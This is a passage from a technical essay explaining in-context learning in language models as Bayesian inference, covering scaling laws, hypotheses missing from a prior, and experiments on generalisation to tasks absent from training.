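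The experiments agreed with this prediction. With few training tasks, heavy-tailed training lost its advantage on shifted tasks. Sequences with strong dependence between distant points also required more training tasks. On one process with long memory, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error, but on a version with shorter memory the error barely changed.

Although they tested only numerical tasks, Azizian and Hasan suggest that the same trade-off applies to text, where a training set with a long tail of rare tasks might improve in-context learning but make generalisation harder.

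### If each example adds less than the one before

So far the evidence has grown in proportion to the number of examples. Suppose it grows with the square root of that number instead, so that n examples carry as much as √n did before. The hundredth example then adds only a twentieth as much as the first. The number of examples needed becomes the square of the old ratio of shortfall to evidence per example, so doubling the shortfall quadruples it. For a one-in-a-million rule, the 6 sharp examples become 28, and the 171 weak ones become about 29,000.

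Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a law of this general type to language models:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b is the prior log-odds, and γ is the evidence from the first example. The exponent α (unrelated to the α in Wakayama and Suzuki's bound) determines how quickly later examples lose weight. With α = 0, the evidence grows linearly with N, as it does for independent examples under Bayes' rule. The square-root case uses α = 0.5, which is an illustrative value, not an estimate.

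The remaining term, a·m, represents activation steering, in which the researchers add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations with strength m. In their account, steering shifts the log-odds by a constant amount regardless of the examples, so it acts like a change in the prior. The law also gives the number of examples at which the odds become even:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Steering changes the starting point of the curve without changing how evidence accumulates, so comparing curves with different starting points can help distinguish a low prior from discounted evidence.

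Most of the experiments used yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The context contained example answers from a persona to which the models initially gave low probability, such as one with narcissistic traits or one that believes life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with up to 128 examples, averaging over 100 random prompts at each length. On held-out data, the law's predictions correlated with the models' probabilities at 0.97 to 0.98. Its predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.91 to 0.97. The law fitted the larger Llama-3.1-70B equally well, although that model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 on a task with flipped labels, which took many more examples than the personas did.

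These high correlations are weaker evidence for sublinear growth than they seem. Bigelow and colleagues held out steering strengths, not longer contexts, so the held-out data hardly test the exponent. They also built the sublinear form into their law because earlier studies had found power-law improvement with context length.

Averaging could also produce some of the apparent slowdown. If half of the prompts switched to the persona after 5 examples and the other half after 50, the average probability would stay near one half between those points, even if evidence accumulated linearly in every prompt. If the examples are partly redundant, a correct Bayesian should also give later ones less weight. Coin flips allow a cleaner test because the correct update is known, and models have discounted evidence there too.

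### Fitting a Bayesian curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, started from the posterior predictive and kept the evidence linear. Their law gives the probability of the next correct example after n examples:

[ρ₊(P₊)^(Kn+1) + ρ₋(P₋)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊(P₊)^(Kn) + ρ₋(P₋)^(Kn)]

The priors of the true task and its rival are ρ₊ and ρ₋, and the probabilities of a correct example under these tasks are P₊ and P₋. If K = 1, the denominator is the probability of the n examples already seen, and the numerator is the probability of those examples plus one more. For the film reviews, with P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.1 and a prior of 1 per cent for the true task, the law gives a 46 per cent probability that the next example is correct after two telling examples, as before.

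K is an efficiency coefficient that lets an example count for more or less than one full update. A value below 1 discounts every example equally. With K = 0.5, a one-in-a-million rule would take 11 sharp examples instead of 6, compared with 28 under square-root growth.

In principle, a complete learning curve is enough to estimate all of these parameters. The final level gives P₊, the level before learning starts gives P₋ if the prior is low, the steepness gives K, and the position of the rise gives the prior. Estimates from a curve that covers only part of the rise are much less reliable, because a lower prior and a higher K can produce similar predictions.

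Arora and colleagues first checked the law on small transformers trained on GINC, Xie and colleagues' artificial dataset. The fitted priors were noisy but, like the true ones, roughly equal, and K generally increased with the length of the examples. They then compared the law with three curves that have no Bayesian derivation, on the GINC transformers and on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The table gives the typical prediction error as a fraction of the average observed probability.

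| Curve | GINC, fitted to all points | GINC, last 95% predicted from first 5% | Seven language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic in log n | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian law was clearly better at extrapolating on GINC. On the language models, the four curves were almost equally good, and most differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, but don't claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian.

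The two nearly tied curves also differ in how fast evidence accumulates. The log-odds of the true task rise in proportion to n in the Bayesian law, but only with the logarithm of n, which is slower than a square root, in the logistic curve (ignoring its adjustable floor and height). If both describe the data about equally well, we can't tell from average learning curves of this sort whether evidence grows linearly.

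The fitted parameters can still help compare two versions of the same model. Arora and colleagues found that post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) reduced Llama 3.1 8B's prior for unwanted behaviours more than it reduced the model's ability to learn them from context.

### The limit set by the context window

A model can use only as many examples as fit in its context. If the window holds L tokens and each example takes ℓ tokens, the largest shortfall that examples can make up is

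(L / ℓ) × evidence per example

when evidence grows linearly, or √(L / ℓ) × evidence per example under square-root growth.

A window of 128,000 tokens holds 2,560 examples of 50 tokens each. If each example provides only 0.117 bits of evidence and the evidence grows linearly, a full window can make up a shortfall of 300 bits. That is enough for every prior discussed so far except one in 10^230. If the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, the same window makes up only 5.9 bits, which is too little to overcome a prior of one in a hundred.

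A model's usable context window may be shorter than its nominal one. Arora and colleagues filled each model's context with examples and found that many models performed worse near the end, so they discarded the last tenth of the data.

Someone who can only add more examples of the same quality can't tell a hypothesis beyond this limit from one the model lacks, but better examples reveal the difference. Under square-root growth, a one-in-a-million rule needs about 1.5 million tokens of weak examples, while the 28 sharp examples would take only 1,400 tokens.

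## Hypotheses the model does not have

Better examples can raise the probability of an improbable hypothesis, but not of one the model lacks. A missing hypothesis has a prior of zero, so its posterior under Bayes' rule is also zero, even if it would have predicted every example perfectly. If every hypothesis in the model's space gives the examples zero probability, their overall probability P(D) is also zero and the posterior is undefined.

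Suppose an experimenter draws a coin's bias (its probability of landing heads) uniformly between 0 and 1. This prior is continuous, so the chance of drawing exactly 0.6 is zero. A learner with this prior can still get as close to 0.6 as it likes, because every interval around 0.6 has a positive probability. A bias is missing from a prior, in the sense used here, only if the prior gives zero probability to some interval around it.

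### Where the belief goes instead

Posterior probabilities add up to one, so a learner that lacks the true hypothesis must assign all its probability to false ones. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that it concentrates near the available hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average evidence per example for the truth over the hypothesis, so evidence against the closest hypothesis accumulates most slowly.

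Take a learner that knows only two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and considers them equally likely. The coin it watches has a bias of 0.6. The two divergences are

KL(0.6 ‖ 0.8) = 0.6 log₂(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.4 log₂(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.151 bits

KL(0.6 ‖ 0.2) = 0.6 log₂(0.6 / 0.2) + 0.4 log₂(0.4 / 0.8) = 0.551 bits

The 0.8 coin is closer by 0.4 bits, so its log-odds rise by that much per toss on average. The table shows a run in which exactly 60 per cent of the tosses are heads. The last column shows how much the expected log loss on the next toss exceeds that of a predictor that uses the true bias.

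| Tosses | Odds, 0.8 to 0.2 | Predicted probability of heads | Extra loss on the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.029 bits |
| 5 | 4 : 1 | 0.68 | 0.020 bits |
| 10 | 16 : 1 | 0.76 | 0.096 bits |
| 20 | 256 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.147 bits |
| 100 | 1.1 trillion : 1 | 0.80 | 0.151 bits |

The learner predicts best after five tosses. After a hundred, its predictions are five times further from the truth than before the first toss, and it assigns odds of a trillion to one in favour of 0.8, which is the wrong coin. The updating is correct, because the data do favour 0.8 over 0.2 by that much. The predictions get worse because the learner has only those two hypotheses and both are wrong.

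How much a missing hypothesis matters depends on how the predictions are used. A learner scored only on whether it names the more likely side of the coin would show no error, since heads is more likely whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.8. Accuracy can therefore hide a missing hypothesis that log loss would reveal.

Berk points out that the final set may contain several hypotheses, and that the posterior need not then settle on fixed probabilities for them. If the learner above watches a fair coin, both of its hypotheses are equally far from the truth, and each toss moves its log-odds up or down by 2 bits. After 100 tosses, there is a 92 per cent chance that it gives one of the two coins a probability of at least 94 per cent, but which one is random.

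In richer hypothesis spaces, the posterior may not concentrate on the closest hypothesis, even when the prior meets the usual requirement of giving some probability to that hypothesis's surroundings. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) use examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* to show that further assumptions are needed.

### Predicting tasks that training never contained

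A learner can predict well on a task outside its hypothesis space because it averages its hypotheses, and the average may resemble the true function even if no single hypothesis does. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter demonstrated this in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), using small transformers trained on artificial functions. Each training prompt contained up to 100 noisy points from one function in a large finite set. Because the set was finite, they could calculate the exact Bayesian prediction and compare it with the network's.

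In one experiment, researchers trained a network only on step functions, each flat except for a single jump. When they gave it points from a smooth line, it predicted an approximately smooth curve. Many different steps were compatible with the points, and averaging steps that jump in different places produces a gradual slope.

In another, half the training functions were waves of one frequency and half were straight lines. The network learned to predict slightly sloping waves, although it had never trained on one. Averaging shows how this is possible. If the posterior is split evenly between a wave of height 0.2 and a line of slope 0.4, the prediction is

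½ × 0.2 sin(3πx) + ½ × 0.4x = 0.1 sin(3πx) + 0.2x

which is a lower wave on a gentler slope. Müller and colleagues note that earlier work by Yadlowsky and colleagues had suggested that transformers couldn't do this.

So absence from the training tasks is a poor test of what a model can predict. But this kind of generalisation has limits, some of which come from Bayes' rule. The learner must give the right hypotheses enough weight to get a useful average, but it weights each hypothesis by how well it fits the data on its own. Müller and colleagues tested this with steps that could go down as well as up, and with data that rose and then fell again.

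Suppose the data are at 1 in the middle third and 0.5 in the outer thirds. An even mixture of a step from 0 up to 1 and a step from 1 down to 0 reproduces this shape exactly, but each step alone is off by 0.5 on both outer thirds. At the experiment's noise level (a standard deviation of 0.1), these errors lower each step's log-likelihood by an average of 8.3 nats per point. A smaller step, from 0.5 to 0.75, loses only 2.1 nats per point, so the posterior strongly favors it and the prediction is much too flat. More data make this worse. Both the exact posterior and the trained network flattened the bump in this way.

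The sloping waves have the same problem. Averaging over the kinds of function works while the posterior is still divided between them, but as points accumulate, the posterior settles on one kind and the exact Bayesian prediction gets worse. The network nevertheless kept predicting a sloping wave, which was a worse approximation to the Bayesian answer but more useful for this purpose. Like the networks that Zhu and colleagues tested on unfamiliar priors, it behaved outside its training in a way that the strict theory would not predict.

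Networks do not reliably generalize well where their training data impose no constraint. Müller and colleagues trained 100 simple networks, differing only in their random starting weights, to output 0 for an input of 0 and 1 for an input of 1. All of them learned these two points, but their outputs for inputs between 0 and 1 varied widely. Adding a little noise to the training inputs made the outputs there much more predictable.

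### Which tasks a prompt can reach

If a model behaves like a Bayesian predictor, its prior also limits what anyone can do by choosing the prompt. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, asked when a prompt exists that makes such a predictor nearly optimal on a target task. They give a sufficient condition with two parts:

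- the target is a single task, not a mixture of several
- that task has a prior above zero

A long enough prompt can then concentrate the posterior on the target. Such a prompt is guaranteed to exist, but it may be long or hard to find.

A model cannot learn a target in context if the target is "substantially" novel, meaning that it requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture. A coin whose exact bias never came up in training is not substantially novel if training covered the whole range of biases. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say which targets are substantially novel for a large language model, because nobody has an explicit description of its training distribution.

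In-context learning can also fail on a mixture of tasks even when each task is familiar to the model. Genewein and colleagues tested this with transformers and LSTMs trained on tosses of coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, the optimal predicted probability of heads on the next toss under this prior is (h + 1) / (n + 2).

One target was a single coin with a bias of 0.2. The researchers tried every possible prompt of six tosses, and none made the networks optimal. After so few tosses, the prediction still changes too much with each new one. After one head and five tails it is 0.25, and one more head would raise it to 0.33. After 200 heads and 800 tails it would be 0.201, and one more head would hardly change it. The researchers did reach optimal performance with a soft prompt of six vectors, which they tuned by gradient descent and which correspond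 to no token.

The other target was a mixture in which each sequence came from a coin with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The best predictor for this target starts at 0.5, rises to 0.68 after a single head and never goes above 0.8. No ordinary prompt produces this behaviour from a uniform prior, because no sequence of tosses can rule out the biases between 0.2 and 0.8 while keeping both of those values likely. Fifty heads and fifty tails would bring the prediction to 0.5, but they would also concentrate the posterior around a fair coin, so the next head would raise the prediction only to 0.505.

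Soft prompts helped on the mixture but did not reach optimal performance, even when lengthened from 6 vectors to 25. Tuning all the weights succeeded in both architectures. The networks could therefore do the computation, and the obstacle was what they had learned to do with their input. This is the clearest demonstration of a limit that changing the weights removes but changing the prompt does not, although it concerns one-layer networks and coin tosses.

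In principle, a large enough hypothesis space removes the limit. Solomonoff's universal predictor is an ideal Bayesian whose hypotheses include every computable process. Genewein and colleagues show that for every computable target, including mixtures, there is a prompt that brings the predictor close to it. The prompt may have to be extremely long, and it is an open problem whether a short one would be enough.

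### The argument from frozen weights

The sceptic who opened the 2026 online debate applied the idea of a missing hypothesis to learning itself. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A frozen transformer's hypotheses are the computations that its forward passes can perform.
2. A long learning process that works by changing weights is not among those computations.
3. More context does not add to the computations, so it cannot supply the missing process.

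The sceptic's main example was a deep Q-network, which learns to play Atari games by trial and error, adjusting its weights. In his example, a transformer trains on a record of the network's moves over a million iterations, from random play to skilled play, and its developers then freeze its weights. He thought that the transformer, continuing the record, would not keep improving to the point of playing in ways it had never observed, even if all the earlier moves fitted in its context. He granted that Solomonoff induction would succeed, because the actual learning algorithm is one of its hypotheses. A transformer, in his view, converges on whichever trainable forward pass comes closest to that algorithm.

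He drew a similar conclusion about science. He considered a model with frozen weights that is given, in its context, a giant textbook on a field wildly different from anything in its training data. His answer to whether the model could understand the field, criticise it and build on it was "absolutely not". He also described a version of this test that researchers could run, at least in principle. They would remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from the training text, train a model on what remained, then supply the textbooks in context and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicted that the model would fail, and acknowledged that nobody had done the experiment.

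His reason was that the concepts build on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. A student spends weeks on each concept, and her brain changes as she learns. A model with frozen weights has to work through all of them in a single forward pass, with a fixed number of layers, and then do it again for the next token.

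The two thought experiments test different things, though. To continue the Atari record, the model must reproduce a process of discovery, whereas the textbook already contains the results. A model might well be able to use linear algebra after reading a good explanation without being able to invent it. Failing to learn from the textbook would support the claim about layered concepts, but succeeding would not show that the model could replace a long learning process.

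### Whether the premises hold

One reply in the debate draws on some researchers' conjecture that gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning over possible networks. If so, suitable training data could teach a network any computation that its architecture can perform in a forward pass, perhaps including general methods of learning. This is consistent with the first premise, but it makes the set of hypotheses depend on training as well as architecture.

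The experiments count against the more optimistic reading of that reply. Dalal and colleagues' networks never learned to use reshuffled rotations, even though these made up half of the training sequences. Architecture can also rule out something as simple as counting. Müller and colleagues' transformers could not count identical examples, because they had no information about each example's position and attention averages over its inputs. When such a network saw only coin flips that landed heads, its prediction stayed the same however many there were.

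The reply about written reasoning is a more direct objection to the first premise. In a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a transformer with 100 layers can perform only about 100 operations that each depend on the one before. But when a model writes a token and reads it back, the lower layers can use the top layer's result. Writing 10,000 tokens therefore allows about a million such operations, which largely removes the limit on depth.

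The sceptic answered that writing notes changes nothing, because the notes only add to the textbook and the model still has only one forward pass to make sense of them. That seems too strong as a claim about computation. If the textbook defines matrix multiplication, a model that has never seen the operation can calculate one entry, write it down and go on to the next, using only a small part of the definition at each step. The sceptic's opponent added that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that its early layers can use quickly, and to look for another explanation when one doesn't help.

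The sceptic has a stronger argument about how much information tokens can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights takes up 16 million bits, so writing out its state once would take about a million tokens. A model that imitated a million weight updates by recording the full state after each one would need about a trillion tokens. A compact summary of the state might be enough, but whether one exists depends on what the model is learning.

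Being able to carry out a procedure is also different from treating it as a plausible hypothesis. According to work by Schuurmans and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues cite, language models are computationally universal in principle. The sceptic conceded much the same when he said that a model could emulate any computer program from its context without understanding what the program did. But a model that can execute a rule when someone writes it out may still give that rule almost no probability when it sees only examples.

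The second premise is too broad. The sceptic held that the only practical way to know the result of millions of steps of a large learning algorithm is to run them. But the results of some algorithms can be calculated directly. For example, a million steps of gradient descent on a least-squares problem with one coefficient end up at Σxy / Σx². Other learning rules need to remember very little. One participant in the debate trained a small LSTM to imitate a standard rule for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, which only requires a tally of plays and winnings. He reported that the LSTM trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning up to step 100. This is an informal result on a toy problem, but it shows that whether a frozen network has a learning process among its hypotheses depends on which process it is.

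The premise is much more plausible for deep networks, where no comparable shortcut is known. The main evidence offered against it there is algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They recorded the learning histories of a reinforcement learning algorithm and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. The transformer then improved its play within its context, without any change to its weights.

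People disagree about how much the transformer learned about learning. A commenter on *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, an online critique, noted that the tasks were narrow and that the model could learn only from the last few episodes in its context window, which was enough for very simple tasks, but thought some real distillation might be happening. The sceptic, discussing another paper of the same kind, compared its model to someone who beats a video game opponent in two attempts after watching a friend take twenty to find the opponent's weak point. The quick win shows that the person knows the weak point, but it doesn't show that they know how to find one.

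He also proposed a test in which researchers would cut off the training histories well before the original algorithm reached its best performance, then see whether the transformer improved past the highest score it had observed. Passing would be strong evidence that the transformer had learned a method of improvement. He knew of no paper that reported such a result. Another participant thought he had found one but withdrew the claim after rereading the graph.

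If the hypothesis space is fixed and the true process is missing from it, more examples cannot lead the model to that process, just as the learner with two coins never finds the third. The model may still do well, because it will move towards the nearest process it has, and the argument doesn't establish how far that is from the true one. The sceptic accepted that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. He claims that it falls seriously short for learning that takes a person months or years, but his argument doesn't establish at what point this shortfall becomes serious.

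His indirect support included the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on training data. That spending would make sense if models could acquire concepts only in training, but it would make just as much sense if they could also acquire them from context, more slowly and at greater cost.

### Telling missing from improbable

These disputes are hard to settle because an improbable hypothesis and a missing one can produce the same behaviour for a long time. The table compares the earlier learner, whose only hypotheses are coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, with a second learner that also gives the true bias of 0.6 a prior of one in a million. The run again has 60 per cent heads. The total extra loss is each learner's accumulated log loss minus that of a predictor that uses the true bias.

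| Tosses | Prediction, 0.6 missing | Prediction, 0.6 improbable | Total extra loss, missing | Total extra loss, improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 8.5 bits | 8.5 bits |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 16.1 bits | 16.0 bits |
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 23.6 bits | 19.8 bits |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 31.2 bits | 19.9 bits |

If the context window ended at 100 tosses, the two learners would be hard to tell apart, because both are almost certain of the 0.8 coin at that point. With another 50 tosses, only one of them shifts to a different hypothesis.

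The total loss gives a more exact test than waiting for that moment. The probability a Bayesian learner assigns to the examples is a sum over hypotheses, and the true one contributes P(H) × P(D | H) to it. The total can't be smaller than that one term, so

total extra loss ≤ log₂(1 / P(H))

A learner that gives the true hypothesis a prior of one in a million loses at most 19.9 bits in total, however long the sequence. If the true hypothesis is missing, the loss grows without limit, here by 0.151 bits per toss. An experimenter who knows the true rule can therefore calculate the highest prior compatible with a model's total extra loss. After 200 tosses, the first learner's prior for 0.6 must be below one in 2.5 billion, and after 1,000 tosses below one in 10^45. This never proves that the prior is exactly zero, but the difference soon stops mattering in practice.

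The bound assumes that the model updates correctly, so a large total could also mean that it discounts evidence. In a trained network, a sufficiently improbable hypothesis may also behave like a missing one. Müller and colleagues point out that data with a probability very close to zero are as absent from training as data with a probability of exactly zero. As they made the examples less probable under the training distribution, their network stopped matching the posterior and copied the nearest example instead, well before the probability reached zero.

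Stating the rule directly can help distinguish a hypothesis the model lacks from one it failed to infer from examples. A plain statement can provide as much evidence as hundreds of weak examples. If the model then applies the rule correctly to new cases, it was able to represent the rule, and its earlier failure came from a low prior, discounted evidence or uninformative examples. If it still fails, it may be unable to compute the rule, or the statement may have been unclear.

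Tuning the weights can help identify why prompting fails. For Genewein and colleagues' two-coin mixture, none of the prompting methods they tried worked but weight tuning did, which rules out the architecture as the cause. They could try every prompt of six coin tosses because there are only 64. A language model has too many possible prompts for anyone to try them all.

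## Controlled experiments on tasks absent from training

Nobody can list every task in a language model's training text, so a claim that some task was absent is partly a guess. Researchers who train small networks on tasks they choose can tell whether a network is learning a new task or recovering one seen in training. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) draws this distinction.

### New functions from a familiar family

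Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed set of M linear functions. Each function had eight coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each training sequence contained 16 noisy (x, y) pairs from one of these functions, with a noise variance of 0.25. The test functions were new draws from the same distribution, so none was in the training set.

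The researchers compared each network with two Bayesian predictors. One takes the training set as its prior. Its estimate of the coefficients is a weighted average of the M training functions:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σ(y − wᵢ · x)² / 2σ²)

No predictor can have a lower expected loss on the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, whose prior is the normal distribution itself and therefore covers every possible function:

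ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, and the entries of y are the corresponding outputs. Ridge regression is the best possible predictor for the new functions.

A case with one coefficient shows how the two differ. Suppose the training functions have coefficients −1, 0.5 and 2, and the new function has coefficient 1. The inputs are all 1 or −1, and the outputs happen to contain no noise.

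| Examples | Estimate with the training set as prior | Estimate by ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

A predictor that averages over the training functions gives a decent estimate after one example. With more examples, it converges to the training function nearest the true one, while ridge regression converges to the true function.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer's error closely matched the training-set predictor's. The transformer did very well on the functions it had trained on and poorly on new ones. With more functions, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression much faster than the training-set predictor's did.

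Adding training sequences without adding functions had opposite effects depending on the number of functions. With 1,024 to 16,384 functions, the extra sequences moved the network away from ridge regression. With 32,768 or more, they moved it closer to ridge regression, which is surprising because the training-set predictor has the lowest training loss. Raventós and colleagues place a task-diversity threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Too few examples of each function can't explain the result, since the basic training run contained 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of 32,768 functions.

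The training functions did not fill the space of possible functions at the threshold, where the training-set predictor was still far worse than ridge regression on new functions. When the researchers raised the number of coefficients from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold rose only from roughly 2^14 functions to 2^15 and 2^16, although the number needed to cover the space grows exponentially. They also tested whether the network was storing the training functions imprecisely, by blurring each one into a small cloud of nearby functions and choosing the width that worked best on new functions. The transformer still beat a Bayesian predictor with that blurred prior.

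"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means non-Bayesian relative to the training set. A network that matches ridge regression still makes the predictions of a Bayesian whose prior is the whole normal distribution. The new functions were therefore in the network's hypothesis space, even though they never appeared in training.

### Whether memorised tasks or a general solution wins

Other experiments show the same competition. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe it as one between a memorizing predictor, which depends on the tasks seen in training, and a generalizing predictor, which does not. They report that, for a given task diversity, a model trained for long enough moves from resembling the generalizing predictor to resembling the memorizing one, a shift researchers call transience.

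Raventós and colleagues saw transience below their threshold. In a smaller transformer, the distance from ridge regression fell to a minimum partway through training and then grew again. The number of steps needed to reach the minimum increased as M^0.47, where M is the number of functions, so doubling M delayed the minimum by about 39 per cent. Above 1,024 functions, the distance kept falling to the end of training, even in runs of two million steps, which continued past the point where this trend predicted a minimum.

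The general solution may not be permanent above the threshold. Every run is finite, and these runs also lowered the learning rate as they went on, so a much longer run could conceivably return to memorising. But the experiments do show that the general solution can last far longer than extrapolating from smaller sets of tasks would suggest.

Memorising becomes harder and less useful as the number of training functions grows. To memorise 32,768 functions, a network must store the equivalent of 262,144 coefficients, whereas the ridge formula requires none of them. The benefit shrinks because the training-set predictor approaches ridge regression. Two of Raventós and colleagues' results fit this reading. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. Making the smaller transformer wider or deeper raised it, presumably because it had more room to store particular functions.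 More data on the same few tasks can therefore make a model worse at new ones.

### A region left out of training

The new functions in these tests came from a region sampled during training. Azizian and Hasan used test tasks from regions that were rare in training. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, excluded a region from training entirely.

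Each task was a linear function with ten coefficients whose squares add up to 1, so the tasks are points on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap, meaning the points within some angle of a fixed pole. The researchers trained 12 transformers on caps ranging from 15° to 180°, the whole sphere, and tested them on tasks from narrow bands all over the sphere. Each context held 50 examples.

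Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° performed well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. A Bayesian whose prior is the cap can't do this. With enough examples it settles on the nearest task in the cap, as misspecification theory predicts. If the cap ends at 120° and the true task is at 175°, that nearest task is 55° away, and the expected squared error is

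2 − 2 cos 55° = 0.85

on a scale where the opposite of the true task would score 4.

How far the network extrapolated depends on the measure. By share of the sphere, the distance looks small, because a 120° cap covers 94 per cent of it in ten dimensions. But the transition also came at about 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75 per cent, so the share covered doesn't seem to determine where the transition occurs. Along the line through the pole, the coefficient ranged from −0.5 to 1 in training, and the network still worked at −1. This is real extrapolation, but to functions with familiar parts, since every omitted task was the exact negative of one in the cap.

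The transition angle did not depend on depth, since it was around 120° in networks with two, three and ten layers. With noisy outputs it moved to about 135°. Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions at about 135° in a classification task, and at about 60° or 135° for a simple nonlinear family, depending on how they sampled its parameters.

They also trained 480 networks to see how cap size interacts with the number of training tasks, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on too few tasks failed even inside the cap. Others worked throughout the cap but not beyond it. Only networks with both a wide cap and enough tasks succeeded everywhere, so many near-copies of one task would be a poor substitute for varied tasks.

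Narrow training also helped on tasks inside the cap. With few examples, the specialised networks beat ordinary least squares, which fits the coefficients without a prior. The networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares. A strong prior thus reduced the number of examples needed on familiar tasks but made the networks less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

A learned version of least squares would explain why the wide-cap networks extrapolated, because its formula works for any coefficients, including those absent from training. It may also explain why transformers in work by Hill and colleagues, as reported by Goddard and colleagues, could not learn linear functions at right angles to all those in training. A network could ignore an input direction that no training task used without increasing its loss. Goddard and colleagues saw a temporary version of this early in training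 on a 45° cap, when the network behaved as if only the part of the input along the pole mattered.

### Functions of a new kind

A method that works for linear functions still works on an unfamiliar linear function, but results for other kinds of function are mostly worse. According to Goddard and colleagues, Yadlowsky and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers largely failed when the relation between inputs and outputs changed between training and testing, even if training had included a variety of tasks. Yadlowsky and colleagues also doubted that transformers could handle combinations of trained families, but Müller and colleagues have since supplied a counterexample with sloping waves. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* reports some success on function classes absent from training, which again involved a departure from the Bayesian predictor.

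Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, examined what a transformer does when it fails to learn an unfamiliar function in context. They trained three transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, one on linear functions of 20 inputs, one on weighted sums of the inputs' squares, and one on small neural networks. They tested each transformer on all three classes. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit a function from the transformer's training class to the test examples.

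Given enough examples of an unfamiliar class, each transformer's error approached that of a model from its training class fitted to the same examples. For instance, a transformer trained on linear functions did about as well on squares as a linear model would. The transformers trained on linear functions and on squares also showed the jump in error that such models show at exactly 20 examples. A model with 20 adjustable coefficients can fit 20 points exactly even when its form suits them badly, but doing so can make its coefficients very large.

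The closest function a learner can represent can be useless for predicting the target. For inputs spread symmetrically around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated, so the best linear function for predicting x² has a slope of zero. Given more and more examples, a learner restricted to w · x would converge to predicting 0 for every input.

Wang and colleagues also trained on more varied functions from the same class, but this did not help on a different class. This is consistent with the results of Raventós and colleagues, whose added functions and test functions were all linear. In both experiments, models trained on varied functions from one class learned a general method for that class and nothing about others. Wang and colleagues found that a transformer trained on several classes tended to use whichever training function gave the lowest error in the new context.

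Language models can classify reviews when "foo" and "bar" replace "positive" and "negative". Wang and colleagues argue that a model can do this without learning a new task, by finding an earlier example similar to the new input and copying its label. In their artificial version of the task, a linear function sorted the inputs into groups, and each sequence gave the groups new label tokens. A transformer trained with enough different labels handled labels it had never seen. It failed when the researchers replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, even though the context contained the right label. The same reasoning applies to Rong's test with sports and vegetables, which gave odd labels to familiar categories.

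The researchers ran a similar experiment on Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They assigned words to ten labels using a random linear function of the model's own internal representations of those words. Accuracy stayed close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The model did much better when the context repeated the same ten word-label pairs. A GPT-2 model learned the classification task when trained on it, which shows that a transformer can do the task.

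Llama's failure is hard to interpret, however. The rule has no short description in words and takes a great many numbers to specify, so even a learner that had it in its hypothesis space might need a very long context to learn it. Accuracy would be near chance whether the rule was missing from the hypothesis space or only improbable.

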